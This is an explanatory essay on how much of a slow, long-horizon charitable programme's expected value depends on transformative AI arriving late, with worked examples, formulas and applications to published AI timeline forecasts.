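# How much of a long-horizon cause's expected value depends on transformative AI arriving late

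## What the late-AI share measures

The late-AI share of a programme is the fraction of its expected value that comes from futures in which transformative artificial intelligence arrives late or never. It applies to work whose benefits take decades to arrive, such as treating children so that they earn more as adults, preparing coasts for higher seas, or building institutions meant to outlast their founders. If AI transforms the economy before then, some of the benefits may never arrive, and others may reach people who no longer need them. The share measures how much of the case for funding such work depends on AI not transforming the economy soon.

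### Transformative AI and its uncertain date

Transformative AI (TAI) is, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave this definition and listed more concrete conditions, any one of which is enough. AI might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It might be able to do most of the world's full-time jobs, as of 2016, for about what it costs to hire people. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might drive the transition itself. None of these conditions requires AI to match people at everything, so TAI is a looser idea than artificial general intelligence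 (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can.

The definition leaves a lot to judgement. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets Karnofsky's wording beside a broader one from 2018, which requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and says it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution would amount to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it. A practical threshold is probably the most useful for someone funding slow programmes, and the philosopher Toby Ord offers one in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He picks the point at which AI changes civilisation dramatically, because plans that mature after that point will probably be seriously disrupted.

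Nobody knows when that point will come, so a funder needs a timeline distribution, meaning the probabilities a person assigns to each possible arrival date of TAI, including never. Ord argues that a single year is a poor substitute. His own distribution has a median of 2038, but its middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading figure among those who expect AI early, has a median of 2030 for a somewhat different milestone (AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). He still gives about a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away.

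A late world is a future in which TAI arrives after some chosen cutoff, or never. Let the cutoff be 25 years from now. Suppose, purely for illustration, that until TAI arrives, it has a constant 5% chance a year of arriving, compounded continuously. The chance of a late world is then e^(−0.05 × 25), or about 29%.

### A programme in two worlds

A cause is long-horizon when its value depends on years far ahead. If a poor family receives a cash transfer and spends it this year on food and rent, nothing AI does in year ten changes that benefit. A childhood programme, such as a course of treatment for a five-year-old, instead helps her earn more as an adult. She starts work about thirteen years from now, and the extra earnings are spread over her working life. If TAI arrives when she is twelve, she may enter a labour market where her extra earning power counts for little.

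Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, calls the two kinds "fast" and "slow" interventions. His examples are pain relief (fast) and education that raises later earnings (slow). The distinction is not sharp, since a family that buys a cow with the cash has made a slow investment. This is why the example has them spend it on food.

Now collapse all the possible arrival dates into two worlds. TAI comes late with a probability of 30% (the continuously compounded 29%, rounded) and early with a probability of 70%. Let the childhood programme do 10 units of good if TAI is late and 2 if it is early. The 2 stands for whatever the child gains before AI arrives, plus whatever still counts afterwards. Expected value is the average over the possible worlds, with each world weighted by its probability:

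0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.0 + 1.4 = 4.4 units

Late worlds supply 3.0 of the 4.4 units, so the late-AI share is 3.0 / 4.4, or about 68%.

The share is more than twice the probability of a late world because the programme does five times as much good there. The odds of a late world are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of the two values, 10 / 2 = 5, gives 2.14 units of expected value from late worlds for every unit from early ones, which is the same 68%. A programme worth the same in both worlds would have a share of 30%. A programme worth nothing under early TAI would have a share of 100%, however unlikely late worlds were.

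The share can also fall below the probability that TAI comes late, when a programme does more good if TAI comes early. A reader replying to Delaney (2022), *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, suggested that saving a life might be such a case, since AI could lengthen or improve the life saved.

The same two quantities matter in the related debate about when to spend money on making AI go well. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing the probability of each timeline scenario together with the impact a strategy would have in that scenario. Real timelines have many possible dates instead of two, and benefits arrive year by year, but the general formula is the same average taken over more worlds.

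### What the share is not

The late-AI share of 68% counts all the programme's benefits in worlds where TAI arrives late, including those that arrive in the first 25 years. Suppose that in the late world half of the 10 units arrive in the first 25 years and half afterwards, and that in the early world both units arrive in the first 25. The expected benefits after year 25 are then 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units, or 34% of the total, which is half the late-AI share. For example, the share includes what the child earns at twenty, which requires only that TAI not arrive for about fifteen years. So 68% somewhat overstates how much of the value strictly requires a late arrival, and the figure will change with a different cutoff even if the programme stays the same.

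If a funder learned that TAI will be early, the programme's value would fall by about 55%, from 4.4 units to 2. This is less than the 68% late-AI share because the probability assigned to the late world would move to the early one, where the programme is still worth something.

Retained value, a separate figure, is the programme's expected value with the timeline taken into account, divided by its value if TAI never arrived. If the programme is worth 10 units both in a late world and in a world without TAI, retained value is 4.4 / 10, or 44%. This is the number to use when marking down an existing cost-effectiveness estimate that ignores AI.

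Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from planning to real impact, and that the chance of TAI within five years is about 1 in 5. He counts a book that comes out too late as worth nothing, so the project keeps 80% of the expected value he would naively have given it. With the cutoff set at five years, the book has a late-AI share of 100%, because all of its value is in worlds where TAI takes more than five years. Its retained value is 80%, because Ord gives those worlds about an 80% chance. Someone who saw only the late-AI share might well give up on the book, even though it keeps most of its expected value.

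### Share and size

The late-AI share is a ratio, and a ratio carries no information about how much good a programme does. Four invented programmes, each with the same budget and the same 30% chance of late TAI, make the point:

| Programme | Value if TAI is late | Value if TAI is early | Expected value | Late-AI share | Retained value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfer, spent this year | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 30% | 100% |
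| Childhood programme | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 68% | 44% |
| Small programme that pays off only in late worlds | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 100% | 30% |
| Large programme that pays off only in late worlds | 100 | 0 | 30.0 | 100% | 30% |

The last two rows have the same share and the same retained value, but one is worth twenty times as much as the other. The childhood programme loses more than half its value to the AI timeline and is still worth more than the cash transfer, which loses none. So the late-AI share alone doesn't show how valuable a cause is.

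The late-AI share can fall even as the programme gets worse. If the probability of late AI is 10% instead of 30%, roughly what Kokotajlo leaves for the years beyond 25, the childhood programme's expected value drops to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 units, below the cash transfer's 3. Its late-AI share also drops, from 68% to 36%, because late AI is less likely.

A high share does show that the argument over a cause should be about the chance of late TAI. The cash transfer is worth 3 units whatever that chance is, and the childhood programme is worth more only if the chance is above 12.5%. Two donors who agree on every fact about child health can therefore disagree about which to fund because one puts the chance at 30% and the other at 10%.

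In *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and a co-author (2025) separate two claims that people often run together. The first is that AI undercuts work in other areas, so that it achieves less than it seemed to, and the second is that AI outweighs that work, because the same money would do more good if spent on AI. They examine only undercutting, and find that it depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. Research on healthcare infrastructure in a poorer country is probably useless if AI transforms the situation next year, but might be extremely effective if the change is 20 years off.

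The late-AI share and retained value both concern how far AI undercuts a cause. A programme could keep 95% of its value and still be a worse use of money than AI safety work. A commenter on the post therefore objected that if AI nearly always outweighs other causes, it hardly matters whether it undercuts them. This is a fair objection when choosing between causes, but it matters less to someone who already works in global health, or has decided to give to it, and must choose among its programmes.

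### How the question reached global health funders

In a July 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to give and work where they can do the most good, Cook addressed "neartermists", by which he meant people who work on or donate to global health or animal welfare. He argued that if funders knew AGI was one year away, and that slow interventions would have no effect after it arrived, they should spend everything on fast ones. He acknowledged that funders may never be in that position, but said a 50% chance of AGI next year should still push them further toward fast interventions than a 10% chance would. The chance that AGI arrives soon therefore acts like an extra discount on slow interventions, and Cook built a spending model to estimate how much the balance might shift. He endorsed the practical conclusions only weakly.

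Jackson Wagner objected in the comments on Cook's post that a funder who believed world-changing AGI was right around the corner, and responded by rushing money into quick welfare gains instead of preparing for the change, seemed almost like parody. Someone also objected that most such funders surely think AGI this century is too unlikely to affect their calculations much. Another reader doubted that this was the reason and guessed that for many people AGI and global health live in "separate magisteria". Cook's impression in a discussion the next month, *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, gives this guess some support: he thought people in other areas mostly did ignore AGI timelines. In October 2022 Delaney argued that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses a discount rate too low for the timelines many AI safety researchers hold.

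Donors have since asked the same question about their own money. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), ScienceMon, a biologist who had pledged part of their income to charity, reasoned that superintelligence by 2040 would leave them either dead or with nobody who badly needed their help, and that both outcomes favoured giving to global health now. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might instead displace almost all human labour and leave billions of people without work or savings, in which case money kept for later could do a great deal of good. They disagree about what the early world looks like, which the 2 represents in the two-world example, and no timeline distribution can settle that.

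The most recent complaint is *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* by Conrad (2026), a grantmaker who funds work on alternatives to meat. He thinks there is at least an even chance that AGI or TAI arrives within one to six years, and that his colleagues are mostly not acting on it. He says he wrote the post quickly and is about 70% confident in some version of its thesis. He recommends funding more work that holds up under short timelines, along with new projects that would do enormous good if TAI came soon. He does not estimate how much of the value of existing grants depends on TAI arriving late.

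## Computing the share from a timeline and a benefit stream

The two-world example took the value of each world as given. A real estimate has to calculate those values from a timeline distribution and a benefit stream, meaning the good a programme does in each future year if TAI does not arrive. The example here uses the simplest stream, one unit of good a year starting now, and assumes that the benefits stop on the day TAI arrives. That assumption is harsh, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, and a later section on what benefits are worth after arrival relaxes it.

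### From yearly benefits to an expected value

A 4% discount rate, compounded continuously, multiplies a benefit t years away by e^(−0.04t), so a unit that arrives in ten years is worth 0.67 today. A stream of one unit per year forever is worth 1 / 0.04 = 25 units today, which is the figure an analyst who ignored AI would report.

Next comes the conditional value V(T), which is what the programme is worth if TAI arrives T years from now. Only the benefits before T count, so

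V(T) = (1 − e^(−0.04T)) / 0.04

The programme is worth 4.5 units if TAI arrives in 5 years, 15.8 if it arrives in 25, and 24.5 if it arrives in 100. The value rises quickly at first and then flattens, because discounting shrinks the benefits of distant years to almost nothing.

The last ingredient is the probability of each arrival date. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that TAI has not arrived by year t. Under the illustrative 5% yearly chance of arrival it equals e^(−0.05t), which is 61% at ten years and 29% at twenty-five. The chance that TAI arrives between two dates is the drop in survival probability from one to the other. Multiply each conditional value by the probability of its date and add up:

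| TAI arrives | Probability | Average conditional value | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 39.3% | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 32.0% | 11.9 | 3.8 |
| In 25 to 50 years | 20.4% | 18.6 | 3.8 |
| After 50 years | 8.2% | 23.1 | 1.9 |

The expected value is 11.1 units. With the cutoff at 25 years, late worlds have a 29% probability but contribute 5.7 of those units, so the late-AI share is 51%. Retained value is 11.1 / 25, or 44%.

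The same steps work for any benefit stream b(t), any discount factor D(t), any set of arrival probabilities p(T) and any cutoff L:

V(T) = sum of b(t) × D(t) over all years t before T

Expected value = sum of p(T) × V(T) over all arrival dates, including never

Late-AI share = (sum of p(T) × V(T) over dates after L) / expected value

If benefits are positive and stop at arrival, V(T) never falls as T grows, so the share is at least the probability of a late world. Here the average late world is worth 19.9 units and the average early one 7.6.

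### Why the chance of arrival acts like a discount

There is a quicker way to the 11.1 units. Consider the benefit that arrives ten years from now. People receive it in every world where TAI takes longer than ten years, and it makes no difference whether TAI then comes in year 11 or never. Those worlds have a combined probability of 61%. So instead of sorting the worlds by arrival date, an analyst can go through the years and weight each year's benefit by the chance that it happens at all:

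Expected value = sum of b(t) × D(t) × S(t) over all years t

For year 10 this gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.61 = 0.41. The answer matches the longer method's because both add up the same items (a benefit in year t, in a world where TAI arrives after t), grouped differently.

When the hazard rate is constant, the discount factor e^(−0.04t) and the survival probability e^(−0.05t) multiply to e^(−0.09t). A 5% yearly chance of arrival therefore has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 4% to 9%, and the stream is worth 1 / 0.09 = 11.1 units. With discount rate r and hazard rate h, a constant stream retains r / (r + h) of its value.

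This result is much older than the debate about AI timelines. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, states it for any reward that might fail to materialise: if the risk has a known, constant hazard rate, a risk-neutral recipient should discount exponentially. (If the hazard rate is itself uncertain, the rule no longer holds, and the next section takes that up.)

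*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the same device for a different reason. It assumes a constant yearly chance that the world leaves its current "epistemic regime", in which past trends are informative about future ones, and it leaves everything after that exit out of the sum. This works like a discount rate, but the reason for it is that we know less about how today's policies will affect people in the future, not that those people matter less. Leaving out a value because nobody can estimate it gives the same total as setting it to zero, even though it doesn't imply a belief that the value is zero.

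The survival-weighted sum gives the total but not the late-AI share, because it doesn't track which world a benefit falls in. The late worlds' contribution is the same sum, except that each year before the cutoff is weighted by S(L) instead of S(t), since in a late world TAI has by definition not arrived in any of those years. In the baseline, late worlds contribute 4.5 units in the first 25 years and 1.2 units afterwards, again 5.7 in total.

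Only 11% of the programme's expected value comes from benefits that arrive after year 25. A funder who learned that TAI was certain to arrive within 25 years should lower the programme's expected value from 11.1 units to 7.6, a 32% reduction. Both the 11% and the 32% are below the 51% share, as in the two-world example.

### The closed form

For a constant stream and a constant hazard rate nobody needs a table. The total is 1 / (r + h). The late part is the sum, over arrival dates T after L, of the probability density h × e^(−hT) times the conditional value (1 − e^(−rT)) / r, which comes to

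(1/r) × e^(−hL) − (h / (r(r + h))) × e^(−(r+h)L)

Dividing by the total gives

share = ((r + h)/r) × e^(−hL) − (h/r) × e^(−(r+h)L)

Suppose that in late worlds the benefits simply ran on forever. Late worlds would then be worth e^(−hL) / r, which is 64% of the programme's expected value in the baseline, and this is the term ((r + h)/r) × e^(−hL). But TAI eventually arrives in those worlds too, and it cuts off the benefits that would have followed. The subtracted term is the value lost this way, 13% of the total. That leaves 51%. (With no discounting at all the formula would divide by zero. The share is then (1 + hL) × e^(−hL).)

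The cutoff is a choice, and the answer moves a long way with it:

| Cutoff (years from now) | Probability that TAI is later | Late-AI share | Value arriving after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 96% | 64% |
| 10 | 61% | 86% | 41% |
| 15 | 47% | 74% | 26% |
| 25 | 29% | 51% | 11% |
| 40 | 14% | 27% | 3% |
| 50 | 8% | 17% | 1% |

So most of this programme's value depends on late AI if the cutoff is 25 years, but not if it is 30. Retained value is 44% in every row because it doesn't involve a cutoff. Anyone reporting a late-AI share should state the cutoff, and preferably give the share for two or three cutoffs.

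One way to avoid the problem is to find the arrival date that splits the expected value in half. In the baseline, that date is nearly 26 years from now, while the median arrival date is 14 years from now. Someone who thinks TAI is more likely than not to arrive before 2041 can therefore be funding a programme that gets half its expected value from arrival dates after 2051.

Most slow programmes take time to produce benefits, and this delay raises the share. Suppose the constant stream begins only in year 10. If TAI arrives before then, the programme is worth nothing. If it doesn't, the situation in year 10 is the same as the baseline at the start, because the hazard rate is constant, except that the cutoff is 15 years away instead of 25. The share is therefore the table's figure for a 15-year cutoff, 74%. Retained value falls to 0.61 × 44%, or 27%. Ord's book is the limiting case, a delayed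 programme whose benefit comes all at once.

### A recipe for any distribution

Real timeline distributions don't have constant hazard rates, and real benefits rise, fall and end. A spreadsheet with one row per year handles both.

1. Enter the benefit expected in each year if TAI does not arrive, and multiply it by that year's discount factor.
2. Keep a running total of these discounted benefits. The total up to a given year is the conditional value if TAI arrives then. (For an arrival partway through a year, count half of that year's benefit.)
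3. Enter the probability that TAI arrives in each year, and add a final row for "later or never", so that the probabilities sum to 100%.
4. Multiply each conditional value by its probability. The sum of the products is the expected value, and the part of that sum from rows after the cutoff, divided by the whole, is the late-AI share.
5. Divide the expected value by the conditional value in the "never" row to get retained value.

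The most common mistake at step 3 is leaving out the long tail. One commenter on the forum copy of Ord's essay for Forethought noted that Kokotajlo's forecast for artificial superintelligence, a more demanding milestone than TAI, runs from 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2195 at the 90th. The exact date of an arrival in the tail hardly matters, though. With a 4% discount rate, the baseline programme has already produced 98% of its maximum value by year 100, so one row can cover all later arrivals, as long as it has the right probability.

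The calculation also works with a coarser table. In his essay for Forethought, Ord summarises Kokotajlo's distribution (for expert-level AI, not TAI) by American presidential terms: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. A hypothetical programme does one unit of good a year for ten years from January 2027, and I assume that if TAI arrives during a term, it arrives halfway through the part of the term that remains.

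| TAI arrives | Probability | Conditional value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 3.70 | 1.29 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 6.85 | 0.89 |
| Later or never | 24% | 8.24 | 1.98 |

The expected value is about 4.4 units. With the cutoff at January 2037, the late-AI share is 45%, nearly twice the 24% probability of a late world. Even on Kokotajlo's timeline, a ten-year programme retains 54% of its value. The halfway assumption is rough, but a yearly table would only refine the figures.

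The same calculation can be done with random draws, which is easier when several things are uncertain at once, such as the arrival date, the size of the benefit and the year it begins. The method is to draw an arrival date from the distribution, calculate the programme's value if TAI arrives then, and repeat thousands of times. The average estimates the expected value. The share is the sum of the values from draws with late arrival divided by the sum over all draws. In the baseline, −ln(u) / 0.05 gives an arrival date, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With 10,000 draws the share usually lands within about one percentage point of 51%, an error much smaller than the uncertainty in any timeline.

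### Other ways of weighting timelines

People who work on making AI go well have proposed their own weightings. The simplest multiplies the probability of each arrival date by leverage, the difference a person's work would make if TAI came then. Forethought compares leverage for fully automated AI research arriving by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

This is the calculation above with the conditional value V(T) in place of leverage, and the late-AI share is the weight that the rule gives to late dates. The value of a stream of ordinary benefits rises with T, since later arrival means more years of benefit, but many people who work on AI risk think that their leverage falls with T. The section on institution-building examines their reasons.

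In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney tentatively suggests that people doing AI safety work plan around the 30th percentile of their timeline distribution, while accepting that in theory they should weight an action's impact in each timeline by that timeline's likelihood. In the baseline, the 30th percentile is about 7 years from now. The date that splits the constant stream's value in half is nearly 26 years away, at the 72nd percentile. Two people with the same timeline can both reason correctly and still plan for dates almost two decades apart because one works on AI safety and the other on child health.

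Some proposed weightings don't follow this rule. In *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, Ladish (2023) asked whether to plan around the median future or the median future in which humanity solves alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). He leaned towards the second, which put his planning date about 30 years out, even though he gave a 70% chance to AGI within 20 years. His approach weights each date by the chance that things go well, whether or not anyone's work made the difference.

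Jackson Wagner replied that we should focus on futures balanced between survival and disaster, because effort changes the outcome there. Some readers turned this into a formula in which leverage is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster if transformative AI arrives at a given date. A date with a 50% risk then gets a leverage of 0.25 and a date with a 10% risk gets 0.09, whereas Ladish's approach would favour the safer date by 90 to 50. Neither weight is right for a deworming programme, because the programme doesn't work by changing the odds of disaster.

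Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 post in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, moves further away from arrival dates. Its author, who posts on forums as tlevin, thinks people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made and how much influence they will have at the time. The post calls the resulting distribution DIAL, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". Its example is someone choosing between a two-year master's degree in public policy starting in January 2027 and an entry-level policy job straight away. The degree makes them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and has no effect after that.

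If TAI arrives at the end of 2033, which the author uses as a stand-in for a median forecast, seven years of work without the degree has the same impact as five years with it at 1.4 times the impact per year. When the author spreads the arrival date over a distribution, the degree comes out slightly ahead. The author then weights each period by decision importance instead of arrival date, using rough figures endorsed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. These put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Up to 2036, starting work at once covers 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance, and taking the degree first covers 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

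Adjusting for leverage reverses the result. The author multiplies the weight of the period before 2029 by 3 and that of the period after 2036 by 1/3, arguing that early work is more neglected and easier to aim. Rescaled to 100%, the four periods have weights of 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Starting work immediately covers about 87 percentage points of this weight, and doing the degree first covers about 60. The degree would have to double the person's yearly impact to break even.

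The author says the multipliers may well be totally wrong, since they come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 survey. But the conclusion about the degree is more robust than that suggests. The degree loses as long as the multiplier on the years before 2029 exceeds 1.2, and the multiplier on the years after 2036 doesn't affect the choice. A sceptic would do better to question the 40% boost, or the assumption that it disappears after 2036.

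The DIAL distribution resembles the survival-weighted sum in that it puts a weight on each period of work. But the survival probability S(t) depends only on the timeline and can only fall with time. Decision importance can rise before it falls, as it does between Greenblatt's first two periods, and some of it comes after TAI arrives, when the benefits in the calculation above have already stopped. The leverage multipliers also depend on who is doing the work and what it is for. A child's extra earnings in 2028 aren't worth three times as much just because that is a good year to influence AI policy, so a funder who used the DIAL weights to mark down a childhood programme would be adjusting for something that doesn't affect it.

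## How the shape of the timeline distribution changes the share

People usually summarize their AI timeline as a median, the date by which they think TAI is as likely as not to have arrived. A median isn't enough to calculate a late-AI share, because the share depends heavily on the probability of late arrival. Two people who agree on a median 14 years away may assign very different probabilities to TAI arriving after year 25.

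### Four timelines with the same median

In the baseline the hazard rate is 5% forever, which puts the median 13.9 years away. Another forecaster might assign a 20% chance that TAI never arrives, perhaps because governments ban it, and a 7.1% hazard rate in the other 80% of worlds. Their median is 13.8 years away, found by solving 0.8 × (1 − e^(−0.071T)) = 0.5 for T.

Both people would answer 2040 if asked for a single year. But the chance of a late world is 29% in the baseline and 34% for the person who allows for "never" (0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−0.071 × 25)). The late-AI share of the constant stream rises from 51% to 62%.

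Most of the difference comes from the worlds where TAI never arrives. The stream is worth its full 25 units there, so they contribute 0.2 × 25 = 5.0 units, or 41% of the 12.2-unit total. The other worlds contribute 0.8 / (0.04 + 0.071) = 7.2 units, 2.6 of which come from late arrivals, by the closed form in the last section. Late worlds, including those where TAI never arrives, supply 2.6 + 5.0 = 7.6 of the 12.2 units.

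A lognormal distribution is another common choice. It is a bell curve in the logarithm of the arrival time, so TAI is as likely to arrive before half the median time as after twice the median time. Its long right-hand tail suits AI timelines. Ord's essay for Forethought plots the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo and two other AI forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians are far apart, but Ord points out that all three curves have the same skewed shape, stretched by different amounts.

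Here are two lognormals, one wide and one narrow, beside the other two timelines. All four have a median of about 14 years.

| Timeline | Middle 80% of arrival dates | Chance of a late world | Expected value | Retained value | Late-AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 5% hazard rate | 2 to 46 years | 29% | 11.1 | 44% | 51% |
| 20% never, otherwise 7.1% hazard rate | 2 years to never | 34% | 12.2 | 49% | 62% |
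| Wide lognormal | 2 to 95 years | 35% | 12.0 | 48% | 63% |
| Narrow lognormal | 7 to 26 years | 12% | 11.0 | 44% | 19% |

(The wide lognormal has a standard deviation of 1.5 in the logarithm of arrival time, and the narrow one 0.5.)

The late-AI share ranges from 19% to 63%, while retained value barely changes. The narrow lognormal has few very late arrivals, but it also has few in the next five years, when the programme would have achieved little. These differences from the baseline cancel out, so the two have almost the same expected value. A rough median is therefore enough for marking down a cost-effectiveness estimate, but not for working out how far the case depends on late AI. News that TAI was certain to arrive within 25 years would cut the baseline value by about a third, but would lower the value on the narrow timeline only from 11.0 units to 10.1.

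### Which part of the tail matters

The wide lognormal and the timeline with a 20% chance of "never" give almost the same share, although TAI always arrives eventually under the lognormal. This is because discounting leaves little value in the distant future. At 4% a year, the stream is worth 24.0 units if TAI arrives in 80 years and 25.0 if it arrives in 800. Moving the 20% probability from "never" to "in exactly 80 years" only lowers the share from 62.2% to 61.6%.

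The shape of the tail has little effect on the share once its total probability is fixed. Every late world is worth at least 15.8 units (TAI in year 25) and at most 25 (never). With the early worlds in this example held fixed, the share is 53% if all 34% of the late probability is at year 25, and 65% if it is all at "never". So a funder should spend time estimating how likely TAI is to take more than 25 years, and very little on what happens after 2100.

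Probability close to the cutoff can change the share a lot. If the 20% sits at year 26 instead of "never", the share is 56%. If it sits at year 24, the share is 25%, even though expected value differs by only 0.15 units between the two cases. The jump comes from where the analyst placed the cutoff, which is another reason to report the share for several cutoffs.

These results depend on discounting. Without it, a stream of one unit a year is worth T units if TAI arrives in year T, so its expected value is the mean arrival time. That mean is 20 years in the baseline and 43 years for the wide lognormal. In the lognormal case, 57% of the expected value comes from arrival dates more than a century away, which have a combined probability of only 9%, and nobody has a good way to check that part of the forecast.

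The mean arrival time is infinite if there is any chance that TAI never arrives, and it can be infinite even if TAI is certain to arrive eventually. Suppose the survival probability roughly halves each time the horizon doubles, so that it is 50% at 14 years, 33% at 28 and 20% at 55. The sum of these probabilities over all years grows without limit, because each doubling of the horizon adds about ten to it. The late-AI share then approaches 100%, and retained value is undefined because it is infinity divided by infinity.

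Few programmes produce benefits forever, so in practice even an undiscounted stream of benefits has a finite value. A child's extra earnings, for example, stop when she retires. If the undiscounted stream lasts 50 years, it is worth 20.9 units on the timeline with a 20% chance of "never", and the late-AI share is 72%. Anyone who doesn't discount future benefits therefore has to specify when they end.

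"Never" also covers very different futures. A deworming programme's benefits would carry on if a treaty permanently stopped AI development, but many of them would not if a nuclear war ended AI research, so it would be a mistake to count the nuclear-war worlds at 25 units each.

### Turning published forecasts into survival probabilities

Forecasters rarely publish a survival probability for every year, but a few points are enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

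It is easy to misread this as "experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050". The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so each percentage has to be multiplied by 80%:

- by 2039, 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 75% = 60%
- by 2100, 80%

Subtracting these from 100% gives survival probabilities of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The unconditional median, where the survival probability falls to 50%, is around 2056. Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional median is also later than the headline year.

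Even the 40% is approximate, because the median answers of 80% and 2050 may have come from different experts, and the product of two medians isn't generally the median of the products. A better estimate would multiply each expert's answers together and then take the median, which requires access to the individual answers.

The calculations below fill in the years between the published points with a lognormal that has one width below the median and another above it, each chosen to match the published figures. As a check, the curve fitted to Ord's median of 2038 and his range of 3 to 100 years gives a 21% chance of TAI within five years, close to his own estimate of 1 in 5, which was not used in the fit.

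The tail is less certain because Ord's three numbers put 40% of his probability between 12 and 100 years from now but don't determine where in that range it falls. The fitted curve gives a 33% chance of a late world and a share of 60%. Joining his published points with constant hazard rates instead gives 39% and 69%. Asking a forecaster directly for the chance beyond the cutoff would remove most of this ambiguity.

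In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the "first general AI system" in November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. These quartiles don't show how the last quarter of the probability is spread after October 2036, so the fit has to assume a shape for it. In an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters put 1.7% of the probability beyond 2199, where a curve fitted to the quartiles would have put about 0.6%. An extra percentage point of "never" would raise the October share by about three points, so the Metaculus shares here are probably a little low.

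The same constant stream, the same 4% discount rate and the same 25-year cutoff give these results:

| Forecast | Milestone | Chance it takes more than 25 years | Expected value | Retained value | Late-AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI system | 9% | 5.8 | 23% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo, as reported for Forethought | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% | 6.2 | 25% | 33% |
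| Metaculus, June 2026 | First general AI system | 14% | 7.7 | 31% | 36% |
| Baseline | TAI (illustration) | 29% | 11.1 | 44% | 51% |
| Ord, for Forethought | TAI | 33% | 11.9 | 48% | 60% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, by agreement of the panel | 58% | 16.9 | 68% | 75% |

The share ranges from 30% to 75% across these forecasts, and the programme is worth almost three times as much on the expert panel's timeline as on the Metaculus one. Retained value rises with the share in this table, although it didn't when the median was held at 14 years. These forecasts differ mainly in how late they are overall, and a later timeline raises both the share and retained value.

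### Forecasts of different things

Some of the rows don't measure the arrival of TAI. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the Metaculus criteria, which include reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The judges in that test try to expose the machine and can exchange text, images and audio with it. A company could announce a system that meets those criteria years before AI transforms the economy or reaches the villages where a deworming charity works. For such a charity, the Metaculus rows probably understate the chance of a late world.

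The expert panel's definition is much more demanding. It requires a commercial AI system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. TAI might well arrive before any system meets that definition.

The same panel also answered a question closer to the one a funder cares about. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on the "Technological Richter Scale", which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave, on average, a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level of the rise of humans. The agriculture level and above seems the nearest match to Karnofsky's definition of TAI, with a 35% chance by 2040. That is well above the 20%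 chance the panel implies for AGI by 2039. (Some of the gap may come from comparing averages with medians.)

A constant hazard rate of 3.1% gives a 35% chance by 2040. The late-AI share is then 69%. If electricity-sized change counts as TAI too, the chance by 2040 is 70%, the hazard rate is 8.6% and the share is 27%. The experts' answers are identical in both cases, and the whole difference comes from which level of impact would make the programme's benefits stop. A funder can often say more about that than about AI, for example by asking whether electrification made childhood health programmes pointless. (It didn't.)

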